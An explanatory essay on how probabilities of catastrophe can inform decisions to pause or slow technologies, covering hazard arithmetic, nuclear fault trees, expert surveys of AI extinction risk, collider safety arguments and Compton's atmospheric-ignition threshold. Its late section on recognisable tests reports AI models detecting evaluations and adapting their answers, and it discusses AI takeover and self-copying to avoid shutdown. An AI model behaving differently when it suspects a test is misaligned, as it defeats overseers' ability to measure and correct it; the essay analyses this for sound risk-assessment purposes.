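# Using Probabilities of Catastrophe to Decide Whether to Pause or Slow a Dangerous Technology

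## What a probability of catastrophe says, and which decisions it can inform

A catastrophe estimate is a stated probability that a technology will cause a specified disaster. Physicists have produced these estimates for particle colliders, engineers for nuclear reactors, and biosafety researchers for laboratories that alter dangerous viruses. Lately most of the argument has been about artificial intelligence, where researchers and company heads call their estimates "p(doom)". Some regulatory proposals from 2026 would require an AI developer to slow down or stop if its estimated risk was too high.

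Suppose a regulator learns that the next stage of a technology carries a 1 percent chance each month of irreversible disaster, and the developer wants permission to go ahead. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026, uses 1 percent per company per month as an example of a legal limit. To decide, the regulator also needs to know how many months the stage will last, whether the 1 percent already assumes the precautions the regulator is considering, and what dangers would remain if the regulator refused.

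### The four parts of an estimate

An estimate can guide a decision only if it specifies which outcome it covers, over what period, under which policy, and compared with what alternative. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on how AI could cause a civilisation-scale disaster, similarly requires anyone who applies such a probability to define the event, the setting in which people use the AI, the time span, and the evidence and assumptions. If one of these is missing, a figure of 10 percent can mean very different things.

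Take the outcome. "Doom" generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and people could recover from some collapses. The chance of a permanent loss that comes through a catastrophe is

P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given the catastrophe),

so a 10 percent chance of collapse with even odds of recovery is a 5 percent chance of permanent loss. The 10 percent could also leave something out. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, people could lose meaningful control of their future through gradual institutional change, without any event that fits the definition of the catastrophe.

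Even "irreversible AI takeover" has no obvious starting point. The AI Futures Project considers late markers, such as a billion deaths, and early ones, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centre. Governments may have lost the power to intervene well before a late marker, so early markers are more useful to a regulator. But they are also vaguer and harder to agree on.

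The period a probability covers matters just as much. A 10 percent chance of disaster between now and 2100 would come to about 0.14 percent a year if the danger were spread evenly. A 10 percent chance each year would come to a 65 percent chance over ten years.

The comparison people most often leave out is with the background hazard, the danger that would continue without the technology. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) sets out an argument of this kind for building superintelligent AI sooner. If the AI were safe, it could help humanity through other dangerous transitions, such as the spread of synthetic biology, whereas a delay would mean facing those transitions first and AI afterwards. If that is right, part of the 10 percent replaces risk that people would have run anyway. But the background hazard depends partly on policy, and the same essay suggests slowing the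 dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones as a way around the argument.

It is often unclear which policy an estimate assumes. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using features built into AI chips to support international agreements, models whether states would keep to a deal, which requires a probability of catastrophe. The available survey answers gave an overall probability, which already allowed for the possibility that countries would coordinate. A state considering breaking a deal needs the probability without coordination, which is presumably higher, so the paper used 10 percent as a floor. With that floor, and a limit on how much a state could gain by winning the AI race, defection looks rational only to a state that puts its odds of winning at 3 to 1 or better.

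Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, which plots many published estimates on one axis, warns that the figures are not strictly comparable because they differ in their definitions of doom, time horizons and conditions. Two people may therefore both give 10 percent despite disagreeing widely, or give 5 and 50 percent because they are answering different questions.

### Adding up a monthly hazard

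The regulator's 1 percent is a hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time. As Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of slowing AI development, a total (or cumulative) hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of

P = 1 − e^(−H),

where e is about 2.718. At a hazard of 0.01 a month, H is 0.12 after a year and P is about 11 percent. After 18 months H is 0.18 and P is about 16 percent. These are a little lower than the 12 and 18 percent that simple multiplication would give, because the danger in a later month counts only if the world has got through the earlier ones. The gap widens with time. Five years at the same rate gives 45 percent, and ten years gives 70.

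The formula can also convert a probability into a cumulative hazard, which is useful for comparing policies. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible takeover, and that a system of safety assessments could lower this to around 40 percent. The 75 percent covers the 18 months between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. The 40 percent corresponds to 0.51. The assessments would therefore have to remove almost two-thirds of the hazard to reduce the probability by less than half.

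A regulator can misread a probability of catastrophe in two ways. The first is to mistake one company's figure for the whole industry's. If three companies each run a hazard of 1 percent a month and the hazards simply add, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 30 percent, compared with 11 percent for one company. The second is to assume that an average risk is spread evenly over time. A hazard of 0.2 percent a month for a year, followed by 2.6 percent a month for six months, gives the same 16 percent chance of catastrophe as a steady 1 percent a month for all 18 months. A regulator who looked only at the first year's figures would think the technology fairly safe. The AI Futures Project expects a similar pattern, with less risk early in the period.

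### Why slowing down does not reduce every danger

The hazard rate also depends on the source of the danger. Gan uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard accrues for as long as a technology of a given power exists or is in use. The longer an AI model runs, for example, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more powerful version, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on the size of the advance rather than its speed. Gan compares the two to dangers on a mountain expedition, where thin air and cold threaten a climber on every day spent high up, while the risk of a fall comes with each stretch climbed.

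Slowing down therefore adds exposure to state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it reduces the total risk only if people use the extra time to lower the hazards. If a stage of development takes 12 months, with a state hazard of 0.005 a month and a total step hazard of 0.06, the cumulative hazard is 0.12, which again gives the regulator's 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Stretching the stage to 24 months alone doubles the state hazard to 0.12 and leaves the step hazard at 0.06, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 16 percent. If the extra year allows safety work that halves both hazards throughout, the total falls to 0.09 and the chance to about 9 percent.

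A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and the step still lies ahead when the pause ends. In Gan's simulations, a rule that caps the monthly hazard raises the total risk by 20 percentage points when safety research is only a quarter as productive as the main scenario assumes, because a lower hazard over many more months can add up to more danger. This result depends on how the model is set up. In a version that keeps the underlying hazards fixed and halves the productivity of safety research, the same cap lowers the total risk by about 5 points.

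The clean separation is a simplification, since a developer in a hurry may also test less. Gan's model represents that effect as missing safety knowledge, which increases both kinds of hazard.

### From monitoring to a ban

The regulator's options run from watching to prohibition. They differ in who can choose them, and they act on different parts of the hazard.

| Decision | What it does | Effect on the hazard | Who can take it |
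|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Tracks abilities and incidents | None directly | Developers, outside evaluators, government agencies |
| Require reports | Makes developers disclose tests, risks and accidents | None directly, though it may change conduct | Legislatures, or regulators with existing powers |
| Restrict use | Bars some uses or users | Lowers state hazard | Developers, regulators, legislatures |
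| Slow | Spreads the same advance over more time | Adds state hazard, leaves step hazard | Governments, or developers acting together |
| Pause | Stops development until a date or condition | Suspends step hazard; state hazard continues | A developer for its own work, a government for its territory |
| Moratorium | Stops development until someone lifts the order | As for a pause, with no set end | Governments, alone or by agreement |
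| Ban | Prohibits development with no plan to resume | Ends step hazard where it holds; existing systems still carry state hazard | Legislatures, or states by treaty |

The milder steps mostly provide information. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that AI companies publish what they know about the automation of their own research, and that Congress require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. It also wants a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likewise treats transparency laws and data collection as early steps that keep later options open. These measures make sense across a wide range of probabilities because they would do far less harm than a ban if the estimate turned out to be wrong.

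For the entries in the middle of the table, it is harder to say who can act. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. Companies would have to agree on common limits, and some forms of this coordination are legally difficult without government support.

A company can pause its own work without anyone's permission. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to stop together when tests reveal dangerous abilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause in that situation. It is less clear whether they would. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises Anthropic for retreating from its commitments to pause, and finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to decide. The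 institute is not neutral, since it organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, but its findings matter for any estimate that assumes a company will stop when it has promised to.

Governments have more power but are slower to use it. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause with little preparation. But some of the project's proposals may need Congress, and an international pause would need at least one other country to agree. AI legislation in the United States has largely stalled, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, but that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

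### The risk depends on the choice

All of these decisions change the probability that was supposed to inform them. Amodei raises this objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, and how societies govern them. Amodei therefore considers it fundamentally wrong to imagine, as people sometimes do, that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. On this view, decisions about how to build AI matter as well as the decision whether to build it.

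This criticism of a single, all-purpose p(doom) seems right. Suppose an expert thinks that the risk is 50 percent without regulation and 5 percent with it, and that there is an 80 percent chance governments will regulate. The expert's overall estimate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50, or 14 percent. A government that reads "14 percent" may decide that the danger does not justify regulation, even though the figure is that low only because the expert expected regulation. To decide whether to regulate, the government needs the separate estimates of the risk with and without regulation.

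So the objection is a reason to ask for more probabilities, one for each policy on offer. Amodei's own case for slowing down relies on such a comparison. The September essay argues that an extra year or two, spent on making AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, could greatly reduce the risk, but it doesn't give the probability of disaster with or without the slowdown. Choosing a policy changes the odds but still leaves the outcome partly to chance, since nobody controls how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

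Some forecasters already give estimates in this form. *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* describes an early attempt, which brought forecasters and subject experts together to identify which policies would most reduce the risk from AI. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under a plan with strong international cooperation and at 75 percent if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the group's own plan for an international slowdown. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo define the outcome differently, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but their estimates for a cooperative plan differ by only about 8 points, compared with 68 points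 between Greenblatt's best and worst cases.

An estimate of this kind may need to describe a policy more specifically than "pause". In Gan's main scenario, a well-timed 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 55 percentage points if the computing power it frees goes to safety research, but by about 12 points if all the computing power goes to serving customers. Both figures depend on an assumed productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

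The policy also has to be one the decision-maker can choose. Greenblatt's 7 percent is of little direct use to a national regulator, who cannot order other countries to cooperate. The regulator needs an estimate of the risk under a domestic rule, averaged over the ways foreign governments and companies might respond.

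## How catastrophe probabilities are estimated, and how far they can be trusted

Regulators who want to know the risk under each policy can't count past cases, because the disasters in question have never happened. Engineers handle this by calculating the probability of a disaster from smaller failures that they can count, such as stuck valves. For AI, most published figures are the judgements of forecasters and researchers, though some modellers now start from tests of AI systems and ask experts to estimate the rest.

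Risk estimates in other fields also rely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares today's warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and notes that those engineers had no large trials to draw on either. Risk managers often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities from experts, because doing nothing is also a choice. Estimates differ in how much they rely on measurements.

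### Event trees and fault trees

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted an estimate of the accident risk from American nuclear power stations. No commercial reactor of the type then in use had melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one adviser wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which took three years and cost about four million dollars. It became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its document number, WASH-1400.

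Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one of those systems to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Suppose a large pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and emergency cooling fails one time in 100 when needed. The core would then melt in this way about once in 100,000 years.

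The team examined thousands of possible paths and added up the probabilities of those that ended in a meltdown. The total was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 a year for the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980. The team estimated that its accident probabilities could be off by a factor of five either way, which puts the chance of a meltdown between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000 per reactor per year.

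Multiplying probabilities along a path works only if the failures are independent. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 100, independently of each other, both will fail one time in 10,000. If a fire or a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the chance of losing both is about eleven times as high. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and they rarely have enough data to estimate how often it happens.

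The Commission asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated". They blamed sparse data, poor statistics and the treatment of common cause failures. They also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study had concluded. Other errors made the estimated risk too high, such as not accounting for operators' ability to improvise, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

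In The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme, Lewis explained that the group was sure only that the study had understated its uncertainty, and had no reason to believe that reactors were more dangerous than Rasmussen had thought. The industry disputed how large the understatement was, but even an industry-commissioned reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, found the error bars too small by a factor of 13. The reply also argued that the study's estimate of the average risk was probably 12 times too high. The Commission withdrew its support for the study's estimate of the overall risk. The anti-nuclear group WISE International quotes the Commission as saying that it "does not regard as reliable" this figure.

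There was too little operating experience to test the study's estimate. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years. That many reactor-years without a meltdown can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year, and the study's estimate was 200 times lower.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 300 reactor-years is 1.5 percent, and at the top of the study's range it is 7 percent. The accident fits the Lewis group's view that the range was too narrow, though one accident cannot prove that the estimate was too low.

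The study did better at ranking the dangers. It had found that small leaks, routine shutdowns that go wrong and human error contributed much of the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the Commission's priorities still didn't reflect this. At Three Mile Island, a routine shutdown led to a small leak through a stuck valve, and the operators misunderstood what was happening. Lewis and colleagues had judged the method sound, and regulators kept using it, eventually to check reactors against numerical safety goals. For other technologies too, a fault tree can be a good guide to what to fix first even when its estimate of the overall risk is off by a large factor.

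### Asking forecasters and researchers

An AI takeover has no component parts whose failure rates can be measured, so most estimates come from asking people. Three exercises had large enough samples, or asked carefully enough, to deserve attention. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023, which paired people who were worried about AI with people who were not. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of researchers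 who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Exercise | Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various risks | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023 | 11 sceptics (9 of them superforecasters) and 11 concerned experts | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned 20% |
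| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2,778 published researchers, though not all received each question | AI causes extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, no date given | 5% |
| Same survey, different wording | As above | The same outcome, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |

The last two rows are a reason not to quote such surveys to the nearest percentage point. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median twice as high. Different people answered each version, and many of them probably picked a round number that felt about right. The survey is decent evidence that a typical AI researcher takes the danger seriously, but it is little help to a regulator trying to determine whether the risk is 5 percent or 10.

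The 2023 follow-up is more informative about why people disagree. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates barely changed. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk, not to the sceptics' arguments.

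Both groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap.

Timing explains more of the gap between the two groups than is apparent from the headline figures. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, to a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics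 started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

The organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly, so neither 0.12 percent nor 20 percent represents expert opinion as a whole. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the concerned participants, so that group leaned towards people who already thought AI risk was important. The superforecasters had earned their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years. No one has a track record on human extinction, and the tournament could not reward anyone for being right about it.

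News coverage of newer surveys has tended to focus on findings other than probability estimates. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold that policy opinion whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent. Some individuals have given their own estimates. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covers another insider's estimate. Such statements are good evidence that well-informed people are alarmed, but weak evidence for the particular number unless they include the reasoning behind it.

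### From test results to harm

A risk model for AI tries to do for misuse what WASH-1400 did for meltdowns. The modeller lists the steps between an AI system's abilities and the harm, puts a number on each, and multiplies. Take an attempt to start an epidemic with a home-made pathogen, using invented figures. Suppose that 50 people a year seriously try. One in 10 of them obtains the materials and instructions, 1 in 20 of those completes the laboratory work, and 1 in 5 of the finished pathogens causes an epidemic:

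50 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.05 epidemics a year,

or about a 5 percent chance each year. If an AI system doubled the success rate in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the chance would rise to nearly 10 percent.

Usually nobody has measured how much AI changes a given step in a cyberattack, so modellers ask specialists to estimate it from the AI's test performance. For example, they ask how often a certain kind of attacker would succeed at breaking into a small company's network with help from an AI system that could solve test problems up to a stated difficulty. The specialists compare answers, discuss them and revise, but inferring success in real attacks from test scores is still mostly guesswork.

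*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial that directly measured whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This is better evidence than a high score on a written biology test because the trial included the hands-on work where beginners are likely to go wrong.

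Entering "no effect" into the model would be a mistake, though. Suppose the trial had two equal groups of about 76, and 5 percent of novices would succeed without AI. If AI doubled that rate, there would be about four successes in the unaided group and eight in the other, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A null result would therefore be compatible with both the 5 percent risk and the 10 percent risk in the example above. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the trial's result is closer to a lower limit on how much current models can help a novice than to an estimate.

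Modellers disagree about whether splitting a problem into steps makes the overall estimate more accurate. Specialists find narrow questions easier to answer, and critics can challenge a particular number instead of the whole conclusion. But a simple chain of steps leaves out how people react. If AI makes an attack profitable, more criminals will try it, and victims will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the yearly damage directly can at least try to allow for both reactions.

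If experts agree on the probability of every step but still disagree about the overall probability, they must disagree about the structure of the model, and multiplying the agreed steps hides that disagreement. A sensible check is to ask experts for the overall probability as well, and investigate when it differs from the product of the steps.

The probability of losing control of AI is harder to estimate than that of AI-assisted crime, because there is no baseline rate of attempts and no agreed list of steps. Greenblatt's estimates of takeover under different plans, for example, are judgements about whole scenarios. A regulator can reasonably demand a step-by-step estimate for AI-assisted crime, but a precise-looking one for AI takeover may contain no more evidence than a single overall judgement.

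### When the argument itself may be wrong

Every method so far yields a probability that holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very unlikely disasters this condition can matter more than the calculation. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

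The expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The second half of the formula accounts for model uncertainty, which can come from a flawed theory, a bad model of the problem or an arithmetic error.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed. The first half of the formula is then almost exactly one in a billion. The second half depends on how likely the disaster would be if the argument failed:

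| Risk if the argument is flawed | Contribution to the total | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

In the middle row the true risk is a thousand times the calculated one. Lowering the calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A flaw in the argument does not make disaster certain, and for most experiments the first row is more realistic than the last. But a decision-maker has to ask what the risk would be if the argument is flawed, which the expert's number does not measure.

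A one-in-a-thousand chance of error seems reasonable even for competent scientists, who do make such mistakes. When the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was about two and a half times what they had predicted.

A second argument helps if its flaws are independent of the first's. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is then one in a million. If they share an assumption, the second adds much less.

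Model uncertainty usually raises tiny probabilities, which were the concern of Ord and colleagues, but it can lower large ones. Suppose an argument puts the risk of AI takeover at 50 percent but has a 30 percent chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 5 percent. The total is then 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5, or 36.5 percent, which is more than a quarter below the original estimate but still far too high to ignore. The two groups in the 2023 project differed in roughly this way, as the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and the concerned group gave them more.

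### The colliders at Brookhaven and Geneva

Physicists had already faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to open a collider that would smash gold nuclei together at record energies. Some people feared that the collisions could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. In the worst case, it would convert any ordinary matter it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

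The laboratory asked four physicists to assess the danger. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and colleagues, 1999) gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets do not exist or would not form. It also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei at energies comparable to the collider's, and they have hit it for billions of years without destroying it. If n natural collisions have passed without disaster, the chance per collision is probably not much more than 1/n, and a collider that produces N collisions has a risk of roughly N/n at most.

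The Moon's survival is reassuring only if some strangelets created by cosmic rays would last long enough to do harm. Anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the stationary Moon keeps moving at high speed and might break up first, whereas a strangelet created in the collider, where two beams meet head-on, could emerge almost at rest.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will Relativistic Heavy-Ion Colliders Destroy Our Planet?*, tried to avoid this by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often. Dar and his colleagues concluded that the risk from the collider was below 2 in 100 million.

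Even a very small probability of global catastrophe can mean many expected deaths. Kent (2004), in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes*, multiplied the probability by the six billion people then alive. A risk of 2 in 100 million allows for 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound from the Brookhaven review, about 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000. No one would approve a physics experiment that was expected to kill 120 people. Kent accepted that the Brookhaven physicists relied mainly on their theoretical arguments, but objected to the suggestion that the bounds inferred from nature were reassuring by themselves.

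Kent's calculations give upper limits, so they don't show that anybody would have died, only that the evidence from nature was too weak on its own to show that the risk was acceptable. Under the formula, that evidence is more useful as a limit on the risk if the theory is wrong. If the theoretical case had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the bound of 2 in 100 million still held in that event, the risk from a flawed theory would be at most 2 in 100 billion. The two arguments together are much stronger than either alone, provided that they don't fail for the same reason.

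According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists had not published any probability that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. No human argument is that reliable, and the chance of an error in the physics is dozens of orders of magnitude larger, so 10⁻⁴⁰ can describe the risk only on the assumption that the whole argument is correct. A court or funder weighing the experiment should have asked how many independent reasons there were to think it safe, and what would remain if the best one failed.

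### How well have forecasters done on AI?

Nobody can score forecasts of catastrophe, but many of the same kinds of people have predicted how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

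Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would have little effect on employment or output by now.

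The superforecasters' record counts against their low estimates of catastrophe only to the extent that they assumed AI would develop slowly. Rosenberg and colleagues found that neither progress in most AI capabilities nor AI's near-term economic effects would much change either group's views on extinction. A sceptic can accept that AI has developed faster than expected and still think that killing everyone would be hard, or that society would respond in time.

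The misses may also be less independent than they look. Todd attributes being too slow partly to doubting, in early 2025, whether a recent acceleration would last, and partly to misreading how benchmark scores rise, since a jump from 2 to 4 percent can be as big a step as one from 10 to 20. If other forecasters shared that doubt, many of their misses had a common cause, and the record is closer to one large mistake than to a dozen small ones. The record is still a strong reason to distrust estimates that depend on dangerous AI being decades away, but a weaker reason to prefer an estimate of 20 percent to one of 0.12 percent.

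AI may change who makes these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but leaves open how well they answer conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Regulators need answers to conditional questions to compare the risk under each possible policy. AI could produce those estimates cheaply, but forecasting elections well would not show that it can forecast extinction accurately, and the same is true of human forecasters.

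### Tests that the model can recognise

Engineers can test a pump 1,000 times and expect it to behave the same way in service, but that assumption is now doubtful for AI, because a model that notices it is being tested may give the answers that evaluators expect. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

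A risk estimate can be far too low if the model behaves better when it detects signs of a test. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no dangerous behaviour. If the model behaves the same way outside the tests, they can be 95 percent confident that it behaves dangerously in fewer than about 0.3 percent of similar situations. But if it always behaves well when it detects signs of a test, and it detects them in 96 percent of the tests, only the other 40 results show how it ordinarily behaves. The upper limit then rises to about 7 percent.

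This is close to the worst case. A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would, and the 96 percent figure does not measure how often suspicion changes behaviour. But evaluators cannot assume that it never does, and more tests of the same kind would not help much.

More realistic tests can make models less likely to suspect that they are being tested, and developers can also watch how models behave in real work. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has other AI systems search for misbehaviour. This avoids some of the problem because it doesn't require a convincing artificial test. But the AI Security Institute finds that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. A developer who offers a low estimate of the risk from misaligned AI should therefore have to show how much of that estimate depends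 on tests that the model could have recognised.

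## How much risk is too much

Even a perfect estimate of a risk would not settle how much risk is acceptable. Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, may have been the first person to set a maximum acceptable probability for a disaster that would kill everyone. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei fuse and release enough energy to fuse the nuclei around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned.

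### Compton's three in a million

Compton described the decision years later to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published the interview in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Kent's summary of the interview, in a paper on collider risks, Compton would not go ahead with the bomb tests if calculations proved that the chance of catastrophe was greater than three in a million. The calculations put it slightly lower. Three in a million was thus the threshold, and the account gives the estimate only as "slightly less".

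Retellings have muddled Compton's threshold. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the correct figure of three in a million. Nautilus has the right number but reverses the burden of proof, so that Compton would proceed only if the calculations came out below it. If nobody can calculate the probability, the test goes ahead in Kent's version but not in Nautilus's.

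Although the threshold may be genuine, the estimate almost certainly isn't. At Los Alamos, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always larger, even if nitrogen reacted much more readily than they expected. Their "safety factor" was the ratio of losses to gains, not a probability. They admitted a "distant probability" that the burning might spread in some more complicated way, but as Kent points out, they gave no figure for this and nothing from which to calculate one.

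Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, dates their written report to August 1946, over a year after the first test, but Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, recalled that the physicists had settled the question before the test. Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also described a new calculation that assumed a 375-megaton explosion and deliberately exaggerated reaction rates. In that calculation, the burning died out after adding less than 2.5 percent to the explosion's energy, and Batzel called a runaway reaction "completely impossible".

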